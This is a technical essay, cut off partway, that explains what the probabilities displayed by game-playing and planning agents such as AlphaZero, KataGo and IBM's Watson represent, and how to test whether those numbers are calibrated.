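# Are the Probabilities That AI Agents Show for Their Actions Calibrated, and What Do They Reveal?

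## What a percentage beside an option can mean

A planning or game-playing agent is a program that compares the actions available in a situation and carries one out. Many such agents show users the comparison. A Go program prints a percentage on each candidate move, and a language model that plays a game can write one next to its answer. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often things happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Whether an agent's percentages are calibrated depends first on what each one is a probability of, which differs between displays that look alike.

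### The parts of an agent, in a game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the player with more of the board at the end wins. Here the agent is a program that plays Go, and an action is placing a stone on a free point. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its probability of taking each action in a given position. A policy may give one move all the probability or spread it over several.

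A *value function* takes a position and estimates the player's chance of winning from there (outside games, it estimates future reward). An *action value* estimates the same thing, assuming the player makes a particular move now and then follows its usual policy. An action value depends on that policy because a sharp attacking move may win for a strong player but lose for a weak one who cannot follow it up. In *search*, the program looks ahead by simulating possible continuations and uses the results to correct its first estimates.

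*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its single neural network reads the board and returns a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A search then simulates a series of games from the current position, favouring moves that have had few visits so far, that the network rated as probable and that did well in earlier simulations. At the end, it turns the visit counts into a distribution over moves. Training moves the outcome estimate towards the result of the finished game and the move probabilities towards the distribution that the search produced. The move probabilities are therefore trained to predict the program's own choices after longer calculation.

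In the teacher mode of AutoGo, an open-source Go program, a dropdown lets the user choose which number to display for each top move. The options are the move's win probability after search, the raw probability that the policy network gives the move, and the value network's estimate for the resulting position before any search. The same move can therefore show three different percentages, depending on the option selected.

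### Four readings

A *choice probability* is the chance that the agent will pick the option. It describes the agent's behaviour without implying that the behaviour is good. AutoGo's raw policy numbers are choice probabilities, but only for the network playing without search. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, a 2020 paper on variant rules for chess, describes AlphaZero's equivalent numbers as weights assigned at a "first glance", which set the order in which the search examines moves. The program then plays the move that the search visited most, so a first-glance weight of 30 percent does not give a move a 30 percent chance of being played.

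An *outcome probability* is the chance that the agent will succeed if it takes the option. When a task can only end in success or failure, value functions and action values are outcome probabilities, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) defines them that way. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, but its successor AlphaZero, which also plays games that can be drawn, estimates the expected outcome, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An estimate of 0 is consistent with a certain draw and also with a game that each side will win half the time. If that estimate is rescaled to "50 percent", it is an expected score, and the probability of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

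A small example in Russo's paper shows that an agent's probability of choosing an option can differ from the option's probability of success. The agent chooses between two slot-machine arms, one that succeeds 49.5 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50.5 percent of the time. If it pulls them equally often, its choice probabilities are 50 and 50 percent. If it then retrains by imitating only its successful pulls (a common technique, and the subject of the paper), its choice probabilities become 49.5 and 50.5 percent. These match the success rates only because the agent started from an even split and succeeded half the time overall. An agent that had worked out which arm is better would choose it 100 percent of the time but succeed on only 50.5 percent of its pulls.

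The gap can be much wider than that, even for an agent that acts optimally. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step task in which the first action secures success and the second makes no difference. An optimal policy can choose either second action with equal probability, so a display of choice probabilities would show 50 percent when success is certain. The paper's practical example is a robot arm moving with an empty gripper. Opening or closing the gripper then has no effect on the result, but a model that learned from experts who did either at random may show high uncertainty about which to do.

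A *best-option probability* is the probability that an option is better than every other one available. It measures certainty about which option is best, so it can be near 100 percent for a move that will probably lose, if every other move is clearly worse. Researchers who design adaptive experiments routinely use this quantity. In Thompson sampling, a method for deciding which option to try next, the program draws a random estimate of each option's quality based on the data so far, then tries the option with the highest estimate. As *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) points out, this makes each option's choice probability, the chance that the program picks it, equal to its best-option probability.

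With a small change to the method, an option's chance of being chosen again differs from its probability of being best. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) proposes a "top-two" version, which keeps drawing until two different options have come up and then, at its default setting, chooses between them with equal probability. When there are only two serious candidates, each gets half the trials, however strongly the evidence favors one of them. The purpose is to keep gathering evidence about the runner-up.

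Finally, the percentage can express a *belief about a hidden fact* on which the choice depends. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) tests language models on Regent Chess, a variant in which a player may secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins. On every turn, the model returns a move and a list of squares, each with a probability that the opponent's royal piece stands there, plus a remainder for "some other opponent piece". If the model gives the queen's square 30 percent, then by the model's own numbers, capturing the queen has a 30 percent chance of winning immediately, though the move's chance of eventually winning the game may be quite different. A follow-up, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), makes explicit that earlier events must already have settled the fact when the model gives its probability.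 The royal piece's location is settled by then, but a win probability does not meet this requirement because the result still depends on moves that nobody has made.

Software from the company VERSES returns both a belief and a choice probability. The worked example in its *Action data reference* is another slot machine, whose player can stay at the start, ask for a hint, or play the left or right arm. One field holds the belief about which arm is better, 50 percent for each. A second field gives each of the sixteen possible sequences of two actions a probability of being chosen. (VERSES calls such a sequence a "policy", an unusual use of the word.) The score behind the second field combines expected reward with the information the agent would gain. A plan to ask for the hint can therefore get a high percentage, because the hint helps the agent find out which arm to play.

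Only some of these percentages must add up to 100 across the options. Choice probabilities must, because the agent takes exactly one option, and so must best-option probabilities, unless options tie. Outcome probabilities need not. For example, three good moves may each win 80 percent of the time, and in a lost position every move may have a near-zero chance of winning. The probabilities in a belief add up to 100 percent across the possible states of the hidden fact, and the number of states can differ from the number of options. The VERSES case has two states, four actions and sixteen plans.

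The sum is therefore a quick but weak check on whether a display shows choice probabilities. Numbers that add up to 240 cannot be choice probabilities, but a total of 100 doesn't prove that they are, because outcome probabilities can add up to 100 by accident, as Russo's 49.5 and 50.5 do. A list cut off after the top few moves, like AutoGo's, can also fall short of 100 even when its numbers are choice probabilities.

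### One option with four correct percentages

Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, and estimates its chances of winning with them at 62, 60 and 10 percent. The table gives four sets of percentages that a designer could show on the screen.

| What the display shows | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 62 | 60 | 10 | 132 |
| Chance of being picked, softmax at temperature 0.1 | 54.8 | 44.9 | 0.3 | 100 |
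| Chance of being picked, agent always takes the top option | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chance of being the best option | 76 | 24 | about 0 | 100 |

The second row comes from a softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Its temperature sets how strongly it favours the top score. A softmax agent picks B nearly half the time because B's estimate is nearly as high as A's. Its overall chance of winning from this position is about 61 percent, which is the average of the three estimates weighted by how often it picks each option. This is only slightly less than the 62 percent for the agent in the third row, which always takes A.

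For the fourth row, suppose the true winning chances differ from the estimates by independent normal errors, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. A's lead over B then has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. Zero is 0.71 standard deviations below that mean, so A's true chance is higher than B's with a probability of about 76 percent. C is too far behind to affect this figure.

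So A can correctly be labelled 62, 55, 100 or 76, and each label depends on different things. If more calculation cuts the error of each estimate to half a point without changing the estimates, A's chance of being the best option rises from 76 to 99.8 percent, while its chance of winning stays at 62 and its softmax percentage at 55. If the designer lowers the temperature to 0.01, the softmax percentage rises from 55 to 88, although the game and the agent's knowledge of it are unchanged. An agent that used the top-two method would pick A about 50 percent of the time.

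If the outcome depends on a hidden fact, the percentage could also be the agent's estimate of how likely that fact is. Suppose A wins 80 percent of the time if the opponent holds a certain card and 20 percent of the time if not, and the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the opponent holds it. A's estimated chance of winning is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 percent. The 70 percent is about the card, so it would be the same beside any option. It still affects which option is better. If B wins 60 percent of the time whether or not the opponent holds the card, A is better only when the agent's estimate for the card is above about 67 percent.

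### Whether the numbers are right, and whether they explain the choice

Displayed probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the event they refer to happens in about 70 percent of the cases shown at 70 percent. Whether a display is calibrated therefore depends on which event it refers to. In a thousand decisions like the one above, the softmax agent picks A about 548 times. Suppose it wins 62 percent of those games, or about 340. A display of 55 beside A is then calibrated as a choice probability, but seems seven points too low if read as a chance of winning. A display of 76, read the same way, seems fourteen points too high. A critic could therefore call the same agent underconfident or overconfident, depending on which number it displays, even though neither number is wrong.

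Each meaning also requires different records to test. Choice probabilities require a log of what the agent picked, and outcome probabilities require results. Best-option probabilities require a better judge than the agent of which option was best, and beliefs require someone to reveal the hidden fact. Readers can't determine whether the percentages are calibrated until the display specifies which meaning it uses.

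Some displays do specify what the percentage means. KataGo Books, a website of opening analysis by the Go program KataGo, has separate columns for the win percentage after search, the network's raw move probability and the number of visits, and its key identifies the win percentage as Black's. Another column gives the uncertainty of the win percentage, with a warning that this is a heuristic and matches no standard statistical measure. Calibration does not apply to this uncertainty number, because there is no event whose frequency it should match. The site orders moves by a mixture of several considerations, so the top move may not have the highest win percentage.

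Designers also claim that the numbers show *why* the agent chose as it did. AutoGo's teacher mode is described as showing where the program would play "and why", and VERSES presents its data as a way to understand how agents came to their decisions. Explaining a choice is separate from being calibrated, and neither guarantees the other. Suppose the softmax agent's estimates are all 20 points too high, so that it rates A, B and C at 82, 80 and 30. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the agent still picks each option with the same probability. Its estimates are badly miscalibrated, but they still accurately show what produced the choice.

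Conversely, a model could give well-calibrated probabilities without using them to choose its actions. This is possible in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, the Regent Chess follow-up, which asks for the model's belief about the royal piece separately from its move.

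## How to test whether the percentages are calibrated

Let Y be 1 when the event behind a percentage happens and 0 when it doesn't. A display is calibrated if, for every value p that it shows,

P(Y = 1 | display = p) = p.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of successes among the cases in which the display shows p. The condition applies to groups of cases, so one failure at 90 percent doesn't violate it, because one case in ten at that level should fail. Errors can also cancel within a group. If half the moves shown at 60 percent win 80 percent of the time and the other half win 40 percent of the time, the display is still calibrated at 60 percent.

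A stricter condition groups cases by the whole list of percentages instead of by one number. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) calls a predictor "distribution calibrated" if, among all cases given the same list of probabilities, each possible state occurs as often as the list says. To test the beliefs in Regent Chess this way, one would collect every turn with the same list of squares and percentages and check whether the royal piece stands on each square at the stated rate. Identical lists rarely recur, so testers nearly always use the weaker condition.

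### Bins and scores

Even single numbers may not recur often enough to count, so testers sort nearby percentages into bins and compare each bin's average display with its frequency of success. Suppose an agent makes 200 predictions, and only ever shows three values:

| Displayed | Cases | Successes | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 points |
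| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency against the displayed percentage, so if the display is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the left point lies above the diagonal and the right point below it. The agent is overconfident at both ends, meaning its percentages are more extreme than the results justify.

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the example it is (50 × 10 + 100 × 0 + 50 × 10) / 200 = 5 points. This is only weak evidence of miscalibration, because with bins of these sizes a perfectly calibrated agent would have an average ECE of about 3.7 points by chance alone. The two end bins are better evidence of a real problem, since the observed frequency in each is about 2.4 standard errors from the displayed value. The ECE also depends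 on the width of the bins. Wide bins let overestimates and underestimates cancel, and narrow bins contain too few cases to give a stable frequency.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (p − Y)², with p written as a fraction, and lower is better. Bins do help to explain it, though. If a bin has display p and observed frequency f, its average squared error is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The three bins therefore score 0.17, 0.25 and 0.17, and the weighted average is 0.21. Writing b for the overall success rate, which is 0.5 here, the score splits into three terms:

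Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error, 0.005 in the example. The second measures how informative the numbers are, by how far the bins' success rates lie from the overall rate. It is 0.045, and it counts in the agent's favour. The last term, 0.25, depends only on how often the event happens, so the agent can't affect it by changing its predictions. (The split is exact when every case in a bin has the same display, as here.)

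If a screen that shows 50 percent every time replaced the agent, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because half the cases succeed. But it would be useless, because it never separates a likely success from a likely failure. The screen has a better ECE than the original agent but a worse Brier score, at 0.25 against 0.21. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* makes the same point with a forecaster who says 50 percent every day in a place where it rains half the time. It suggests using a *proper scoring rule* instead. A forecaster can optimise these scores, which include the Brier score, only by giving the true probabilities.

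If the original agent kept its groupings but relabelled 10% as 20% and 90% as 80%, its score would improve only from 0.21 to 0.205. Most of the possible improvement would come from telling the cases apart better, which relabelling cannot do.

### Watson's three answers

Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, is an unusually clean test case. In February 2011 it played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's best contestants ever. The host reads a clue, and the first player to buzz in may answer. Players gain the clue's dollar value for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. A graphic showed Watson's confidence in its top three answers and a line marking the confidence it needed to buzz, typically 50 percent, as the IBM researcher Lenchner explains in *Knowing what it knows*.

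*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) defines Watson's confidence in an answer as the likelihood that the answer is correct, which makes it an outcome probability. For each clue, Watson generated several hundred candidate answers, and more than 50 scoring components rated the evidence for those that passed a first filter. For example, for a clue about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A component that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon almost equal scores. Another compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence, and it scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon.

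Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, give the formula that turns these ratings into a percentage. Watson multiplies each rating by a weight and adds them up, together with a constant, to get an evidence score E. A logistic function then squeezes E into the range from 0 to 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−E)).

An evidence score of 0 becomes 50 percent, a score of 2 becomes about 88 percent, and a score of −2 becomes about 12 percent. The weights came from about 25,000 clues that had already aired. Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that these clues yielded 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer, each with 550 features and a label of right or wrong. The fitting procedure adjusted the weights to make the formula's output agree as closely as possible with those labels.

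That is a good reason to treat the output as a probability, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is one. A plain logistic fit with an intercept makes the average confidence equal the share of right answers over the training pairs. Nearly all of those pairs had wrong answers, so the average could match even if confidences near 50 percent were inaccurate. New clues could also differ from the training clues.

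The formula scores one pair at a time, so the confidences for a clue need not add up to 100 percent. In *Watson on Jeopardy game 2 errors* (2011), a viewer's transcription of clues from the second game, two totals exceed 100. For a clue about entering a private place to listen secretly, Watson gave "eavesdropper" 79 percent, "eavesdropping" 49 and "Private eye" 10, a total of 138. For a clue about a loose-fitting dress, it gave "Chemise" 96, "Skirt" 12 and "Blouse" 10, a total of 118, and all three were wrong. The first total is high partly because Watson scored two forms of the same word separately, although evidence for one is largely evidence for the other. Watson had a component for merging such forms before it computed confidences, but these two stayed separate.

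If only one answer to a clue can be right, percentages that total 138 aren't a coherent set of beliefs about that clue. They could still come from a calibrated system, because the calibration condition groups cases across clues, and other clues can offset an excess on one. Calibration requires the average total over all clues to equal the average number of right answers on the panel. With one right answer per clue, that is how often the panel contains it, so an average total above 100 percent would rule out calibration. The 96 percent for "Chemise" doesn't rule it out, since a calibrated system gets one in 25 of such answers wrong.

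The IBM team's published measurements are mostly about discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, rather than calibration. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that would each get 40 percent of questions right if they answered all of them. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so if it answers only the half of the questions with the highest confidence, it gets 80 percent of them right. The second's confidence estimates are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so it stays at 40 percent however few it attempts. Yet the second system could be perfectly calibrated, by showing 40 percent every time. Watson's headline figure, about 85 percent correct on the 70 percent of questions where its confidence was highest, also combines accuracy and discrimination.

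The other metrics that Murdock and Tesauro list don't measure calibration either. If Watson had squared every confidence before showing it, 80 percent would have become 64 percent and 50 percent would have become 25 percent, but the ranking and all of those metrics would have stayed the same. The direct evidence on calibration is a remark in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) that Watson tended to be "slightly overconfident" around 50 percent.

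Calibration mattered most near 50 percent. On a $1,000 clue, buzzing with a true 50 percent chance of being right gains nothing on average. If answers shown at 50 percent were right only 45 percent of the time, each buzz would lose $100 on average. Staying silent also hurts, because an opponent may answer instead. In simulations with average contestants, Tesauro and colleagues estimated that a right answer to an early $1,000 clue raised the chance of winning by 3.25 percentage points, while staying silent lowered it by 0.96. The break-even confidence is then 3.25 / (2 × 3.25 + 0.96), or about 44 percent. They still thought 50 percent may have been a prudent default, partly because Watson was overconfident and partly because its wrong answers often helped opponents find the right one.

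For testing, Watson's great advantage is that anyone who knows the right answer can mark every number on the panel. The second and third answers can be marked even though Watson never gave them, and so can all three when it didn't buzz. The viewer's list did exactly this. (It covers only the clues that went badly for Watson, so it can't supply success rates.)

### Why actions are harder to test than answers

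Watson also had to choose actions, and the percentages for those are much harder to check. On a clue called a Daily Double, a player decides how much to bet before seeing the clue. Tesauro and colleagues discuss a human contestant in an earlier episode who found one when she had $10,400 and her opponents had $11,400 and $9,400. They estimated her chance of winning the game after each possible bet by simulating the rest of the game many times, a method called *rollouts*. If she had a 70 percent chance of answering correctly, her estimated chance of winning was 36.6 percent with a $1,000 bet and 49.9 percent if she bet everything.

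She bet $1,000, answered correctly and won. Her win is one data point for the 36.6 percent, but it doesn't directly test the 49.9 percent, because nobody saw the game in which she bet everything. Even though she answered correctly, we still don't know whether she would have won that game, because having $20,800 would have changed the decisions she and her opponents faced on the remaining clues.

The same gap exists in any log of an agent's play. Y(a) is the result if the agent takes option a. The display shows a percentage for every Y(a), but the log contains the result only for the option the agent took. When a Go program shows 20 candidate moves, 19 of the 20 percentages go untested each turn.

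The log contains fewer independent results than displays. Suppose a program plays 100 games, makes 100 moves in each, and displays a 60 percent chance of winning with every move. The log then has 10,000 displays but only 100 results, because all the moves in a game share its result. Treating the displays as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the win rate, but the true figure is 4.9. Testers can avoid this mistake by drawing one position from each game, or by treating each game as a single unit when they compute the uncertainty.

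Watson's practice matches show how a small number of games limits a calibration test. Before Watson played a series against former *Jeopardy!* champions, the team's simulator predicted that it would win 72.4 percent of the games. It won 70.9 percent of 55 games, with a standard error of 6.1 points. The prediction was close, but 65 or 77 percent would also have been consistent with the result. The standard error for the share of clues that Watson got to select was only 0.9 points, because each game contains dozens of clues. The win-rate test also checks only an average, so a screen that showed 72.4 percent throughout every game would have passed.

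A winning chance also depends on who plays the remaining moves. In Go, under rules that exclude draws and endless repetition, one side is certain to win from any position if both play perfectly, so the true winning chance is 0 or 100 percent. A display of 60 percent could still be calibrated if 60 percent of the positions given that number are wins under perfect play, but checking this would take a perfect player. For imperfect players the chances lie in between, and no single percentage is correct for both a strong program and a club player.

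This applies to the agent's own later moves as much as to the opponent's. In matches simulated from the same starting position against the strongest human contestants, Watson won 62.1 percent when it picked clues from left to right and top to bottom, and 71.4 percent when it used the selection method that the team deployed. Tesauro and colleagues built three models of human opponents from records of past episodes. When Watson and the humans all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 80 percent of the time against average contestants but about 70 percent against the best. A percentage calibrated against one group would be too high or too low against another.

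### The chosen options are a biased sample

Testing the percentages only on the options a program chose can give a badly wrong answer, even when those are the only options with results in the log. Suppose a program shows 60 percent beside 1,000 moves over many games. Of these, 800 are sound moves that would win 70 percent of the time if played, and 200 are flawed moves that would win only 20 percent of the time. The average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent, so the display is calibrated over all 1,000 moves. But if the program plays 150 of the sound moves and 150 of the flawed ones, the played moves win 45 percent of the time on average, and a test on those alone would make the display look overconfident by 15 percentage points.

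| Moves shown at 60% | Sound | Flawed | Winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 60% |
| Played | 150 | 150 | 45% |
| Not played | 650 | 50 | 66% |

The log would contain 300 moves displayed at 60 percent, with a win rate of about 45 percent. A tester would conclude that the program is overconfident by 15 points, but that is true only of the moves it plays, not of all the moves it shows. Formally, P(Y = 1 | display = p) can equal p even when P(Y = 1 | display = p, option chosen) does not.

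A program might play the flawed moves more often than the sound ones if the flawed moves occur mostly in sharp positions, where it misses the opponent's best reply and every other move shows less than 60. The flawed move then has the highest percentage, so the program plays it. The sound moves may occur mostly in quiet positions, where another move shows 62 and the program plays that instead. The opposite bias is also possible. If the program calculates further after producing the display and then avoids the flawed moves, the moves it plays at 60 will win more than 60 percent of the time.

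Decision analysts call a closely related effect the *optimizer's curse*, from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper of that name. When someone estimates the value of several alternatives, takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest, that estimate tends to be too high. This happens even if each estimate is right on average, because an alternative is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated. For example, suppose three moves each win exactly 50 percent of the time, and the program's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the three estimates will average 54.2 percent. With ten such moves, it will average 57.7 percent, though the program still wins half its games.

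The overestimate is worst when the options are close. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaced some wrong simulation results but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move apart. A move that is far better than the rest gets picked even if its estimate isn't too high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same optimistic bias for any procedure that picks the decision that looks best on a set of data and then reports how well it did on that same data. A game program that uses the same batch of simulated games to choose a move and to estimate its winning chance can have this bias too.

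Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If true winning chances vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimates have errors of the same size, an estimate of 60 should become 55. The correction is only as good as its assumptions about how much the options really differ and how large the errors are. A similar paper came out a year after Smith and Winkler's. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that paper's authors, notes that both papers use the same kind of analysis.

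The problem in the table arises because the program's choice depends on the other percentages in the display, while the calibration check looks at one percentage at a time. In theory, the problem would disappear if each option's percentage were correct given the entire display and the program chose using only the display, perhaps with a coin flip. Its choice would then add no information about the result, so the chosen options would be calibrated too. But being correct given the entire display is the stricter condition from the start of the section, and testing it requires whole lists of percentages to recur.

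*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a condition between the two. It requires only that the loss a decision maker expects from the predictions match the loss that actually follows, for every decision maker with at most some fixed number of actions. The amount of data needed depends on the number of actions, not on the number of different predictions that can occur. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses the selection effect more directly. It sets a separate safety margin for each action, using the cases in which its rule would pick that action, so the guarantee holds for the actions it recommends.

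Both methods suit a problem like Watson's better than one like Go. They require the tester to eventually learn a fact, such as the right answer or the patient's disease, and use it to work out how every action would have turned out. In a game, the move helps determine the result, so a tester who sees the result of one move still doesn't know how the others would have turned out.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

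The most direct remedy is to play every option from the same position. The tester saves the position, forces the program to take option A, lets specified players finish the game and records the result, then does the same for B and C. This gives a result for every number displayed and makes clear which players finish the game. Later tests on Go positions use this method.

The number of replays needed depends on the question. Measuring one move's winning chance with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 600 games if the chance is near 60 percent, so measuring 10 moves in each of 100 positions takes about 600,000. But calibration is about groups of moves, so a tester who only wants to know whether moves shown at 60 percent win 60 percent of the time can play each option once, in a large number of positions. The tester should then cluster the standard error by position, since options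 from the same position have much in common.

A more serious limit is that most situations can't be replayed. A simulator can be used instead, but the test is then only as accurate as the simulator, and if the agent's percentages came from that same simulator, the test will share their errors. Replays between copies of a program also don't show how a person would do.

Replaying real games nearly works for one decision in *Jeopardy!*, the bet in the final round. The players write down their bets in secret, then all answer a single clue, and the game ends. Tesauro and colleagues took 2,092 past games in which the leader could still lose, replaced one player's bet with the one Watson's method would have made, and worked out who would have won. Players in second place won 28.2 percent of these games, and would have won 34.4 percent with the new bets. The calculation assumes that a different bet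 wouldn't have changed anyone's answer, which is plausible because the players bet before they see the clue. The same calculation would not work for a Daily Double in the middle of a game, because the other players see the new score and respond to it.

When the tester cannot rewind the situation, they can sometimes run a randomised experiment by having the agent choose among the displayed options at random. The agent then plays the sound and flawed moves shown at 60 percent in their true proportions, 80 to 20, and they win 60 percent of the time. The drawback is that the agent will knowingly take bad options, which is fine in a practice game but unacceptable for, say, a robot near people. The tester should randomise only one decision per game. If the agent plays at random throughout, the results will show how often a random player wins, which the displayed percentages don't estimate.

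An easier method uses the choices the agent already makes, provided they involve some chance. The tester weights each result by one divided by the probability that the agent would choose that option. In the example, the program played 150 of 800 sound moves, or 18.75 percent, and 150 of 200 flawed ones, or 75 percent. If those were its choice probabilities, each sound move it played counts 5.33 times and each flawed one 1.33 times. The 300 results then represent 800 sound moves and 200 flawed ones, and the weighted win rate is 60 percent, as it should be.

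Weighting fails completely for an agent that always takes its top option, since no weight can make up for options it never plays. It is also unreliable for options the agent rarely plays. In the earlier example with three options, the softmax agent picked C 0.3 percent of the time, so one game with C would count more than 300 times, and a single lucky win could dominate the result. The method also requires the probabilities with which the agent actually chose, recorded at the time. The first-glance weights of a program like AlphaZero won't work, because the program runs a search before choosing its move. Choice probabilities must therefore be calibrated themselves before a tester can use them to correct a test of winning chances.

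## Percentages that describe the agent's own choice

A choice probability is calibrated if the agent picks the options shown at 30 percent about 30 percent of the time. This is much easier to test than winning chances, because every decision produces its own result. If the agent makes a fresh random draw at each move, the earlier log of 100 games gives 10,000 independent results instead of 100. Calibration depends on how the agent computes the percentages and, even more, on how it then uses them.

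### Softmax over scores

A neural network that chooses among options usually starts by giving each one a score, which can be any number. The softmax then divides each score by the temperature T, raises e to the result, and divides by the total:

P(a) = exp(s(a) / T) / Σ exp(s(b) / T).

In the earlier example, options A, B and C had scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.10, and the temperature was 0.1. Dividing each score by the temperature gives 6.2, 6.0 and 1.0. The exponentials of these numbers are about 493, 403 and 2.7, which add up to about 899, so the shares are 54.8, 44.9 and 0.3 percent.

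The ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores and on the temperature. A's score is 0.02 higher than B's, so at a temperature of 0.1, A is exp(0.02 / 0.1), or 1.22, times as likely as B. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to 1.49. As the temperature approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1, and as the temperature grows, all the options become equally likely.

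In the example the scores were winning chances, but a policy network's scores usually have no such meaning. Training adjusts them until the softmax percentages fit some target, such as the moves in a set of recorded games. If a designer then changes the temperature, the percentages no longer fit. Suppose a network gives two moves 80 and 20 percent, and people play them at those rates in that kind of position. At twice the temperature, the same scores give 67 and 33 percent.

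According to a post in the forum thread *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, uses two temperatures: a "policy temperature" that changes the network's percentages before the search, and another for choosing the move afterwards. The post recommends a policy temperature above 1, which flattens the percentages, and a move-selection temperature below 1, which sharpens them. A display of this engine's "policy" could therefore show the network's original percentages, the flattened ones, or the ones used to choose the move.

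### Shares of search visits

AlphaZero, as described earlier, chooses its moves by how often its search visited them. In every simulation, the search begins with the move that has the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that began with move a, P(a) is the network's percentage for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves with a high P(a) and few visits. It shrinks every time the search visits the move, so the search also tries other moves.

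At the end, the program turns the counts into shares. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, gives the formula:

share(a) = n(a)^(1/T) / Σ n(b)^(1/T).

With T = 1, the percentages are each move's share of the visits. If three moves got 480, 240 and 80 of 800 visits, they have 60, 30 and 10 percent. The same counts give 78, 20 and 2 percent at T = 0.5, and 94, 6 and 0.1 percent at T = 0.25. MuZero used these three temperatures in turn while it learned Atari games, so that its choices became less random as training progressed.

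*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that visit shares approximate the solution to a problem that balances two aims, putting weight on moves with high estimates and staying close to the network's original percentages. A visit share is therefore closer to a compromise between these aims than to the program's confidence that a move is best. The original percentages have less influence as the number of simulations grows.

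The formula for the compromise follows from the search rule. The search always visits the move with the highest total, and each visit lowers that move's bonus, so over time the totals level out. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as essentially the set of shares that makes all the totals equal. Calling the common total α and solving for the shares gives

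share(a) ≈ (c / √N) · P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α takes whatever value makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the search estimates the winning chances of A, B and C at 62, 60 and 10 percent, while the network initially gave them 20, 70 and 10 percent. To isolate the effect of the number of simulations, assume the estimates stay fixed throughout (in a real search they would change). With c = 1.25, the shares are:

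| Simulations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| 80,000 | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |

After 800 simulations, B has twice as many visits as A, although the program estimates that A is better. A program that plays its most-visited move would therefore play B. A overtakes B in visits only after about 4,000 simulations. The 66 percent mostly reflects the network's initial output, so a viewer would be wrong to read it as a 66 percent chance that B is the best move.

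Small searches distort the shares in other ways. MuZero used 50 simulations per move on Atari games, so its shares could change only in steps of 2 percentage points. In one experiment on the game Ms. Pac-Man, its developers trained it with fewer simulations than the game has actions, so a share of zero may mean only that the search never tried an action. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* adds that when a search discovers a strong continuation late, the shares may not reflect it until many more simulations have run. During AlphaZero's training, Silver and colleagues also randomly disturbed the network's percentages at the start of each search to make the program try unusual moves.

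### The "policy belief" of active inference agents

Active inference is an approach to building agents in which each plan gets a single score, the *expected free energy* or G, and lower scores are better. *Tutorial 1*, Heins's guide to the open-source library pymdp, shows how to compute G for an action. The agent first predicts the state that the action will lead to and what it will observe there. It then calculates how uncertain the observation would be even if the state were known, and how far the predicted observations are from the ones its designer set as preferred. G is the sum of these two quantities.

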